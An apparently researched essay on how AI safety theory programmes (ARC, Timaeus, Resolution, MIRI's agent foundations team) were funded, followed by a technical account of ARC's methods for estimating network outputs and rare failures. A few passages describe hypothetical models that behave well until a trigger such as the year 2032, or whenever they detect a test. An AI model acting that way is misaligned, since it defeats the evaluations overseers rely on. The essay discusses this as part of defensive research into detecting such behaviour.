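A call for proposals shows what a funder would like to receive, but not whom it rejected or why. None of the known grants to the younger programs came through either call. Open Philanthropy made its first grants to Timaeus in January 2025, before the second call opened on 6 February. ARC's grants date from 2022, and Resolution's came from direct talks in 2026. The staff may have applied the same standards all along, but the calls can't establish that.

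The amounts don't match the stars, either. ARC's problem had a star, but ARC has no known grant from Open Philanthropy after 2022, though it may not have applied. SLT had no star, and Open Philanthropy openly doubted how well it describes real networks. One of the guide's sample projects was to investigate how deep learning differs from the "idealized limits" studied in SLT and other mathematical theories of training. Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus a few weeks earlier, so it was evidently willing to fund a theory whose fit with real networks was still uncertain. Even if closeness to deep learning determined which programs got money, it doesn't explain the amounts they received.

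Closeness to deep learning was also not enough to earn Open Philanthropy's confidence. Another daggered area, "More transparent architectures", covers attempts to design language models that people can understand more easily. Applicants had to aim to build a model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small public language model, so the work was clearly connected to real AI systems. Open Philanthropy still warned about the area's intellectual appeal and tractability in almost the same words it used for agency research, and repeated that it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals.

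That admission supports an explanation other than closeness to deep learning, namely that funding depended on what the evaluators knew. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 areas were biased towards subjects its evaluators knew and were not meant as a list of the most important research. Mendel, Nadeau and Favaloro (2025), in *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, called the guide "opinionated" and asked for criticism of its priorities. That November, Mendel (2025) wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that if the funder was neglecting some kind of work, there was a good chance that its staff had no time to think about it or could not tell good proposals from bad.

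Evaluators who know machine learning but not decision theory would favour work on neural networks even if they saw no special merit in it. This bias is hard to distinguish from a principled preference for experiments, because measurements are most useful to funders who can't judge the theory directly.

At least one theorist received a grant in those months with no published condition about neural networks. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of a May 2025 grant of $1.65 million for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity theory. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require. The description mentions neither experiments nor neural networks, though the research may involve both. Aaronson is a well-known complexity theorist, so the funder had other grounds for confidence. This is one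 case, but it counts against the idea that every theorist had to produce measurements first.

### Coefficient Giving's statements in 2026

The funder's public statements since its change of name are less specific about theory. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, compares what the field needs with aviation's incident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Its *Build something important* introduces the initiatives the funder would most like to support, but also welcomes other ideas. Neither requires contact with neural networks. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, an advertisement for a research fellowship, mentions drafting part of a future call as a possible task, so more detailed criteria may follow.

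The grants are more informative. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the Resolution grant, its largest ever for AI safety, as a bet on "rigorous alignment research". It also announces an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026, establish an institute where leading mathematicians will work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that up to 30 mathematics professors will spend a semester in the San Francisco Bay Area, learning from and working with the people who develop the most advanced models. The institute aims to quantify the risks of AI.

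Both grants pair mathematics with access to real systems, much as the 2025 criteria recommended. But a new institute has no measurements yet, so Coefficient Giving was funding people and their plan to work with neural networks. An agent foundations group could write a similar plan, though few could include a Fields Medallist.

Resolution also plans to combine theory with small and medium-scale experiments, and is recruiting both theorists and engineers. But part of its case for funding has little to do with closeness to deep learning. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theoretical research has more sources of "ground truth" than "empirical metric climbing", the repeated improvement of a score. One such source is formal proof, which a computer can check line by line. A model that scores better on a safety test, by contrast, may not be any safer.

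If a funder mainly wants checkable work, proofs should count as well as measurements, and agent foundations has plenty of proofs. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe any system people will build.

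## The case that people, researchers' own choices and timing decided it

Agent foundations had checkable proofs long before 2026, so funders' preference for such proofs can't explain why Coefficient Giving promised a theory organisation $160 million that year, two years after MIRI's theorists were looking for work. Funders may have been backing particular people, whatever those people chose to study. Agent foundations may have lost support because its own sponsors gave up on it. Or 2026 may have been a much better year to ask for money.

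### Founders with reputations

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies used to turn text predictors into assistants. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the model is then trained to produce answers that the second network rates highly. Donors could see that ARC's founder had produced something the whole industry used, even if they understood nothing about heuristic arguments. When Christiano left OpenAI to start ARC, Scott Alexander reported it on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, in an item archived by Scene Wiki. Alexander listed Christiano among OpenAI's top alignment researchers and disclosed a personal connection ("I know Paul and think he is generally great"), but didn't say what ARC would study.

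Resolution's founders appeal openly to reputation. Their June 2026 launch post has a paragraph on the standing of their two senior scientists, Geoffrey Irving and Murfet. Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, helped establish RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind and led the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. Murfet left tenure for Timaeus. The founders were explaining why good theorists would want to join them, but a funder had the same grounds for confidence.

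Funders also have little time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz described evaluating applications for SFF in 2024 and 2025. Mowshowitz spent far more than the required hours but still could not investigate all the promising applications seriously, and relied heavily on heuristics. A well-known name, or praise from someone well known, is an obvious shortcut. Manifund believes that early public comments by two of its regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. Manifund had a reason to believe this, because it was promoting its practice of publishing such comments. Coefficient Giving's six weeks with Resolution were long enough to ask others about a dozen researchers but hardly long enough to settle whether SLT describes real networks, although its staff had known Timaeus since at least January 2025.

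It is hard to separate the effect of a researcher's reputation on funding from the effect of the subject, because researchers choose their subjects. A funder who was impressed that Murfet gave up a permanent job for SLT was relying on a credential, but also on a mathematician's judgement that the theory was worth it. People who made their names in machine learning, like Christiano and Irving, also tend to choose problems about neural networks. A funder who looked only at names might therefore make much the same grants as one who looked only at how close the work was to deep learning.

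The most useful comparisons keep either the subject or the organisation the same. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave nearly equal awards to Wentworth and Lorell, who work on the same program. Wentworth has been its public face for years, so the small gap suggests that reputation didn't matter a great deal, although Lorell may have benefited from Wentworth's name. But SFF's early grants to ARC gave millions to both its theorists and its evaluations team within a few months, which suggests that SFF's evaluators trusted the organisation, and perhaps its founder, more than they favoured either subject.

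Credentials explain the amounts poorly. ARC had one of the best-known founders in the field, but its known funding for theory totals about $3.9 million. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden are both on Resolution's founding team, yet their 2024 appeal on Manifund fell far short of its target. Irving's arrival must have helped, but it seems unlikely to account for most of the difference between that result and $160 million.

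### MIRI gives up its own program

MIRI could have afforded to keep its agent foundations team, which left in 2024. That December, MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, having spent about $5.6 million. It had planned its first formal fundraiser since 2019 but dropped it because it already had enough money for just over two years. Money was much tighter in 2016, when 251 donors to a fundraiser gave $589,248 towards a target of $750,000, and MIRI described itself afterwards as still fairly short of funds.

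The team lost its place because Soares and Yudkowsky, the sponsors who had set it up, became increasingly pessimistic as AI improved about such work producing significant results in time. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, the leadership considered giving the team a new focus or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's charitable status. It decided instead that Scott Garrabrant and the others should leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers.

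Abram Demski was one of them. That August, Demski had been out of work for just over a month, had no grant yet, and invited readers of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) to contribute through the subscription site Patreon. Discussions at MIRI, and then the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of Demski's research time that year.

An outside donor could easily take this as evidence against the work itself. The people who had funded agent foundations for a decade, and who knew it as well as anyone, would no longer pay for it even though they had $16 million. Neither ARC's leaders nor Timaeus's gave up their programs like this. MIRI's secrecy can't have helped either, since it left funders with less to judge. Demski felt somewhat burned out by secret research and thought that the lack of outside feedback had slowed it down significantly.

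MIRI received major support in 2020 and 2021 and then scaled back its research, so it didn't need to raise more for some years. Agent foundations looks poorly funded in the grant record for those years partly because MIRI, its main institution, wasn't asking for money.

But MIRI was pessimistic about far more than agent foundations. In its January 2024 strategy statement, MIRI judged the whole alignment field very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and thought that most of the field's work missed or assumed away the central difficulties. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence and should first look for ways to enhance human minds. A donor who deferred to them would have stopped funding ARC and Timaeus as well. Within MIRI, researcher Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote, arguing that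 research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that it should use its agent foundations experience to develop theory in support of regulation.

Distance from deep learning may even have contributed to the loss of hope. One reason MIRI gave for changing course was that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. A short deadline especially disadvantages research that nobody can yet connect to real systems, whereas an unfinished theory of neural networks might still improve a safety test. Soares and Yudkowsky didn't give this as their reason for retreating, however.

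The retreat can't explain why Open Philanthropy restricted its 2021 call for proposals to deep learning, since the team didn't leave MIRI until three years later. It also didn't put off every donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 award to Eisenstat included $251,000 from the track that Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, helped to evaluate. The fund hasn't published their individual valuations, so one or both may have opposed the grant without preventing it.

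### Why 2026 was a good year to ask

Resolution argued for large sums in 2026 partly on the grounds that coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025, making automated experiments feasible. It also cited an AI system's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

The founders want to automate theory as well as experiments because AI systems can produce research faster than people can check it, and some of it will be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Experiments and proofs catch different mistakes, so a program that has both can let more AI systems work at once with less human supervision. The founders even write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments".

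A second check can catch many of the errors that the first one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems propose 1,000 results, of which 50 are right. An experimental test that passes 90 per cent of right results and 10 per cent of wrong ones would leave 45 right and 95 wrong, so about two thirds of the survivors would still be wrong. A theoretical check with the same error rates would then leave about 40 right and 10 wrong. This assumes that the two checks fail independently. If both rely on the same mistaken definition of safety, a wrong result that passes one will probably pass the other. Resolution's founders concede that, because their theories will be simplified, even a formal proof will never remove the need for experiments.

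This argument works best for a theory whose claims researchers can both prove and test on networks, whereas agent foundations can usually offer only proofs. The programs also differ in how precisely they can state their problems. Resolution's founders note that heuristic arguments research has been producing conjectures in complexity theory, which other people's methods might settle. Researchers in agent foundations are often still looking for the right definition, and the founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

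AFFINE drew a similar distinction in a retrospective on its first seminar, held in 2026. Its organisers expected AI systems to keep improving fastest at well-specified problems with a clear test of success, so progress would depend on people who could find the right questions. They also complained that legible work attracts more status and funding, which pushes newcomers towards easier and less important problems. Even so, they quoted Demski as saying that Claude 4.8, an Anthropic model, had made it possible to "just keep going and keep making progress". Agent foundations therefore does gain from automation, though it may gain less than ARC or Timaeus.

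Money was also easier to find in 2026. In July Coefficient Giving announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. It had previously committed $175 million for the year. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) adds that Coefficient Giving had lowered the return it requires from grants from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark. This evidence is about global health, and the standard for AI safety grants may have changed differently. However, Resolution's founders had initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and they received a grant worth up to $160 million.

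Donors expected much more money to come. Resolution looked forward to an "enormous influx" from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who would become rich when Anthropic went public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave at $40 billion a year and wrote that it depended on two stock-market listings. That money couldn't pay for Resolution in the summer of 2026, but the prospect of it gave existing donors a reason to spend faster. They had less need to save for later, and could do more good by building organisations ready to use the new money.

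When money is plentiful, experienced people become scarcer. Coefficient Giving was advertising for founders through Project Tailwind, and Resolution's founders wrote that a shortage of researchers able to join founding teams was delaying the spending of available money. A group with two senior scientists and a working staff was therefore in an unusually strong position. Some of the apparent effect of timing may be an effect of credentials, which counted for more in 2026 than in 2022.

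Timing explains the size of Resolution's grant better than credentials or MIRI's retreat does, but it explains much less about funding in earlier years. Open Philanthropy first funded Timaeus in January 2025, months before the improvement in coding agents that Resolution's founders cite. Timing doesn't explain why Coefficient Giving chose Resolution, either. ARC also does mathematics that AI systems could help with, and Resolution mentions that ARC was scaling up too, but no large grant to ARC in 2026 is public.

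### What Resolution plans to do

Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff working in semi-independent divisions. Its founders gave several reasons for creating one large organisation instead of several small ones. They argued that if superintelligence arrives in a few years, theorists who meet every six months will exchange ideas only a few times. They also said AI companies may refuse to share their best models with groups that lack strong security, which small nonprofits can't easily afford. Different details of the plan support different explanations of the grant.

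| In Resolution's plan | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| A handful of research directors, reporting to Irving, have wide freedom over topics and hiring | People |
| The final choice of research areas depends on which directors join | People |
| The founders expect most of their impact to come from successful automation | Timing |
| Possible areas include SLT, heuristic arguments and agent foundations | Timing, which could help all three at once |
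| The founders will not try to prove safety guarantees for neural networks | People or timing, and it counts against closeness to deep learning |
| The founders cite practical work on models with a billion weights | Closeness to deep learning |

They have asymptotic guarantees in mind, which would show that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training runs long enough on enough data. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to make the training of real models fit those assumptions as closely as it can.

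In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. A theorem might establish that the systems behave safely once each has settled on its best strategy against the other, but it is useless if practical training never gets them there. Resolution hopes to use SLT and other theories of learning to find out which strategies training can reach. SLT might also show when to intervene during training, but it can't determine what behaviour to aim for, and the founders want to use methods such as debate for that.

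For Resolution, Coefficient Giving must have either relaxed its 2025 rule against unrealistic assumptions or decided that the accompanying experiments satisfied it. Those experiments support the deep-learning explanation, and so does the work on models with a billion weights, which are far larger than toy examples. But the billion-weight work, the founders' clearest evidence that their research connects to neural networks, also serves as a credential, since they list it among Murfet's achievements in their paragraph on scientific reputation.

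### The same researchers two years later

By September 2026 Resolution had an agent foundations team made up of Demski, Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen. Gillen announced it in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, writing that they will work "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team", starting with how minds form concepts, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon and junior ones later.

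By January 2026, grants and donations had covered Demski's work for 2025 and 2026, and Demski was asking for money for 2027 in the *Understanding Trust project update*. The research had stayed abstract, and concerned when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties such as safety. A 2024 paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain, and a 2025 follow-up allowed for the possibility that any action could disrupt the agent's own computation. Demski had also written up some ideas closer to machine learning and found someone who wanted to try experiments, but this was a small part of the work.

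Three of the team's five members had worked at MIRI, and they had much the same reputations and subject in 2026 as in 2024, so credentials and closeness to deep learning can't explain most of the change in their fortunes. Timing can explain it, because Resolution now existed and had money, and AI offered a chance to speed up their research. Gillen gives that chance as one reason for joining, but isn't confident that it will help much.

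The people making the decision had also changed. Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant to Resolution, which had publicly listed agent foundations among its possible areas, but Resolution's leaders, who are theorists, presumably chose this team. That fits Open Philanthropy's worry that its staff might fail to recognise good proposals on agency. Neither organisation has published the team's share of the budget or said whether Coefficient Giving knew of the team when it approved the grant.

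The team's new home doesn't reflect greater optimism about its work. Gillen thinks that agent foundations, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he prioritizes slowing the race towards it. Soares and Yudkowsky held much the same view when they ended their support in 2024.

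## ARC's attempt to predict networks from their weights

Gillen's team at Resolution studies agents in general, whereas ARC wants to use a particular network's weights to predict what it will do. ARC can already make some predictions of this kind with less compute than running the network takes, but mainly for untrained networks with random weights.

### Independence as a first guess

ARC's method began with *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. They proposed the rule behind heuristic arguments, which is to assume independence and then correct the estimate whenever somebody points out a dependence.

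Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. A whole number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If the primality of N and N + 2 were independent, both would be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln N)². The sum of these probabilities over all N is infinite, which suggests infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. The same argument wrongly suggests infinitely many pairs one apart, although one number in each such pair is even and 2 is the only even prime. Correcting for this reduces the estimate for those pairs to almost zero and raises the estimate for pairs two apart, because if N is odd then N + 2 is odd as well.

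The same approach works on relu, the operation in a network's layers that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose z comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and we want the average of relu(z) × relu(−z). The true answer is 0, because one of the two factors is always zero. The initial estimate treats the factors as independent and multiplies their averages, each 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, to get 1/(2π), about 0.159. The first correction is ρ/4, where ρ is the correlation between z and −z. Since ρ is −1, the estimate falls to about −0.091. The second correction, ρ²/(4π), brings it to about −0.011, and the next nonzero correction brings it to about −0.005.

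The estimate of −0.091 is impossible, because two numbers that are never negative can't have a negative product, but it is still closer to the true value than 0.159. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can produce impossible estimates at intermediate steps and still arrive at a good one.

This example is also unusually hard, because the powers of −1 never get smaller. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the same corrections to whole networks. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers that multiply by weights and then apply an operation such as relu.) If each layer of a random network has n neurons, the correlation between two of them is typically around 1/√n. With 256 neurons, ρ is about 1/16 and ρ² about 1/256, so the first few corrections make up nearly all of the total. But a neuron's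 correlation with itself is always 1, so Wu and colleagues had to treat such terms separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, their method stopped getting more accurate as networks got wider.

### From one layer to the next

To estimate a network's average output, ARC's algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out what each layer does to it. A small network with input z shows why dependence between neurons matters. Its two hidden neurons are relu(z) and relu(−z), and its output is relu of the first minus the second. That difference equals z, so the output is relu(z), and its true average is 0.399.

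The algorithm doesn't use this shortcut. It calculates that each hidden neuron has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their difference has a mean of 0. If the neurons were independent, the difference would have a variance of 0.682. The average of relu for a normal variable with that mean and variance is 0.329, which is almost a fifth too low. But the neurons' covariance, which measures how they vary together, is −0.159. Including it raises the variance of the difference to 1 and the estimate to the exact average, 0.399.

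In a larger network, multiplying by weights changes means and covariances by exact rules, but relu introduces errors. Its outputs are never negative, so their distribution is lopsided, and treating them as normal loses information. Wu and colleagues keep some of that information through cumulant propagation, which tracks a series of statistics called cumulants. The series starts with means and covariances and continues with measures of how far a distribution is from normal. Tracking cumulants up to order K makes the average squared error shrink in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

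Higher orders soon require a lot of computation and storage. A layer of 256 neurons has almost 17 million third-order cumulants, counting every ordering, although Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to store them. Exact answers are usually impractical to compute, even for normal variables. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) considers the average product of several correlated normal variables. This average is a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs, and 20 variables can be paired in 654,729,075 ways.

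### Beating random sampling

The ordinary way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results, which gives a squared error proportional to 1/N. Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has aimed to make more accurate estimates than this with the same amount of computing. It previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. Neyman reported in ARC's *Competing with sampling* that the new goal had brought the center's fastest theoretical progress since at least 2022.

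Wu and colleagues met the benchmark for some random networks. They used layers of 256 neurons and normally distributed inputs, and checked their estimates by running each network on about 17 billion inputs. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they beat it by a factor of between 10 and 100. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

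They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, their method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof assumes that the operation between layers is a polynomial. Relu is not a polynomial, but the experiments used it and their results matched the theory. The proof covers the average over random networks, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for every network. The method also doesn't yet reduce running time as much as it reduces the number of operations, because some steps account for a small share of the operations but most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

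The trouble with depth led ARC to ask outsiders for help. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* opened a contest in May 2026 to find better estimation algorithms for random networks, starting with networks that had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. (A white-box method uses a network's internals, not just its inputs and outputs.) AIcrowd ran the contest and allowed about 34 billion operations per network, enough to run the network tens of thousands of times. Contestants could use sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithm would not use it.

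The contest then moved to harder networks. The June round used 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. The final round used 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. It offered $100,000 in prizes and closed to entries on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that took a weighted average of a covariance method and sampling, with three quarters of the weight on the covariance method. It scored about 25 per cent better than its baseline. This suggests that at this depth samples still contain information that the available white-box methods miss, though a single entry doesn't refute ARC's expectation.

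ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to find out how much of its research the models can do. A contest with a numerical score suits language models well. Resolution justified its budget by pointing to this kind of automation.

### Estimating rare events

ARC is more interested in predicting disasters that testers may never see than in predicting averages. If a model does something terrible on a fraction p of its inputs, a tester needs about 1/p random inputs to see it once, and about 100/p to measure p to within 10 per cent. Estimating p from N random inputs gives an expected squared error of about p/N. Guessing zero gives a squared error of p², so by this measure it is more accurate than sampling whenever p is below 1/N.

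Knowing a system's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million inputs in total.

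In work first released in 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two approaches to estimating how likely rare outputs of trained language models are. (Gabriel Wu is not Wilson Wu, the first author of the paper on random networks.)

Importance sampling favors inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for that choice. If an input is made 1,000 times more common, each appearance of it counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is right on average, but it can be badly wrong if the search overlooks inputs that produce the rare output.

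Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its activations, the numbers passing between its layers. It then fits a simple distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would lead to the rare output, even if none of the inputs produced it. One version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then pair the first part from any input with the second part from any input, so 1,000 inputs give a million pairs.

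Importance sampling performed best on the models tested, which were transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with only one to four layers. A summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that the white-box methods came second but beat plain sampling. Hilton nevertheless thought white-box methods more promising for models that deceive their testers. For instance, a model might behave well until it detects that the year is 2032, and a search for bad behaviour could easily miss the inputs that trigger the change.

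After these experiments, ARC went back to random networks, where its methods now do much better on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their four-layer networks to output 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of a rare event. They allowed about enough computation for 5,695 samples, which made sampling useless for events rarer than one in 5,695. For events 100 times rarer than that, about one in 570,000, their algorithm's typical error was under 30 per cent. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

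Better estimates could also change training. If a network's training samples never include a certain disaster, training does nothing to discourage it. Developers who could estimate the disaster's probability from the weights could adjust the weights to make it less likely. Wu and colleagues showed that training on such estimates is possible by teaching a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with sixteen, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

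### What counts as an explanation

The algorithm for random networks can't be used unchanged on trained ones. Training gives the weights a lot of structure, and an estimator that assumes there is none may predict that a network will get one answer in ten right when it gets nearly all right. ARC believes that whenever a computation does something that is very unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there is a structural reason. This is the no-coincidence principle. If it holds for networks, somebody could in principle write down the reason and give it to the estimator as advice.

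The matching sampling principle, ARC's current and more exact version, is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its list of weights, that lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator has to do this for typical questions about the network, because an explanation written for a single question could simply state the answer. People needn't be able to understand the explanation, and ARC expects that they often couldn't.

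The explanation doesn't have to account for everything. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits, only ten of which affect the output. The circuit outputs 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. The explanation should state that the other 90 bits don't matter. But there may be no reason why the figure is 49 per cent instead of 50, so the estimator has to find the percentage by checking the combinations.

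Such an estimator must also be mechanistic, a word ARC has never formally defined. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer gives the working rule that it must never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a simple argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first 100 inputs. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no structural reason to expect the same elsewhere would change its answer only for those 100 inputs. This matters if a network behaves well whenever it detects a test, because a sampler could wrongly predict that it will behave well elsewhere. By Winer's rule, activation extrapolation isn't fully mechanistic, because it assumes that activations on new inputs will follow the same pattern as the recorded ones.

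ARC judges whether an explanation is complete using surprise accounting, which Hilton introduced in June 2024. The method measures surprise in bits, where one coin landing heads is worth one bit and ten coins all landing heads are worth ten. It adds the surprise in the facts the explanation relies on to any surprise about the network's performance that remains given the explanation. The explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. An explanation can fail by leaving the performance surprising or by relying on a long list of coincidences.

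### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
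| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial, with no good estimate of accuracy |

The smallest network has to pick the lower of two numbers. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ differ between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of them, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, so their coefficients need to be equal. They are equal to within one part in 2,048, which gives a predicted error rate of one in 2π × 2,048, or about one in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Measuring it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

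The explanation relies on 14 simple facts about the signs and sizes of the weights and 4 about which coefficients are larger, each of which counts as one bit. The two near-equalities count as 11 bits each, since 2,048 is 2¹¹. The total is 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly did about that much selection, so it considers the network fully understood.

This region-by-region approach becomes impractical in larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 432-weight network, ARC's researchers looked for meaningful parts instead. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do; one stores the largest positive number seen before the latest input. They used these findings to design a 22-neuron network by hand, which reached 99 per cent accuracy. But they couldn't explain most of the original network's neurons or predict its 95.3 per cent accuracy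 from its weights. ARC has set matching sampling on this network as an open challenge and would regard success as a major breakthrough.

This is an extremely demanding standard. Most interpretability researchers would be pleased to know what a third of a network's neurons do, but a vague account of a network can't predict a failure rate of one in a million. ARC also argues that researchers who can't fully explain a few hundred weights have little hope of fully explaining billions.

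### Contact with neural networks, and when the money came

ARC's program easily reaches grade one because it makes predictions about trained networks that could turn out wrong. The matching sampling principle is harder to refute, because failing to find an explanation doesn't show that none exists. The program reaches grade two on a small scale, through Gabriel Wu and Hilton's transformers and the smallest AlgZoo networks. ARC's most impressive measurements don't count towards grade two because they come from untrained networks. Nothing yet qualifies for grade three. The only network that ARC is known to have trained on a mechanistic estimate had eight neurons per layer and learned to imitate another small network with random weights.

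Nearly all of this came after ARC's main grants. In 2022, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy gave ARC most of its known theory funding, Christiano, Neyman and Xu had only just introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits, not for networks. ARC's best-developed idea at the time was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report something it knows but doesn't reveal, for example that a burglar has tampered with a security camera. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says the idea made philosophical sense to the visitor, who nevertheless had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

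So ARC's measurements can't have persuaded its first funders, who may have expected the theory to eventually apply to real networks or may have trusted Christiano. ARC gained one new funder after its results improved. Wu and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project for funding their work. The project's grants go up to £1 million, so this could be ARC's largest known theory grant since 2022, but the amount isn't public.

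### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, while Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, people may have only months or years to find another method while dealing with one emergency after another. ARC is meant to have an alternative ready. That method would explain why a network behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict how the network will behave elsewhere, and train the network against any predicted bad behaviour.

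The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. When simulations or calculations have surprised mathematicians and physicists, they have nearly always found a reason eventually. Christiano sees networks as larger than anything they have explained, but not fundamentally different.

ARC is also betting that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the thing to be explained. People both discovered and explained most of the surprising facts in mathematics by hand. Gradient descent now discovers networks with a trillion weights, and ARC hopes that a similar automatic search could find the explanations. Christiano gives this less than even odds. The comparison with mathematics is encouraging but not very strong, because a loss guides gradient descent and nobody has yet found an equivalent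 for explanations.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. These goals include explaining networks trained on real-world data and answering questions about them that no feasible amount of sampling could settle. Counting partial successes, he estimates that ARC's next few years of work would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. He considers this exceptionally good for such a small group. He adds that if ARC's bets are wrong, it may well find out within a year.

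Soares and Yudkowsky withdrew their support from agent foundations because they no longer expected it to succeed in time. Christiano took charge of a program and estimates that it will probably fail too. A low chance of success didn't have to end a program, because the decision also depended on what the person in charge thought was worth doing instead.

Christiano also admits that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and says that explaining the ones in AlgZoo would be a huge milestone. This seems to conflict with ARC's claim to understand the 10-weight network fully. Christiano was most likely thinking of a general method that could scale up, whereas ARC's researchers explained that network by hand. Winer also admits that, in the search for structure in trained networks, ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and writes that continued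 failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Matolcsi's objections

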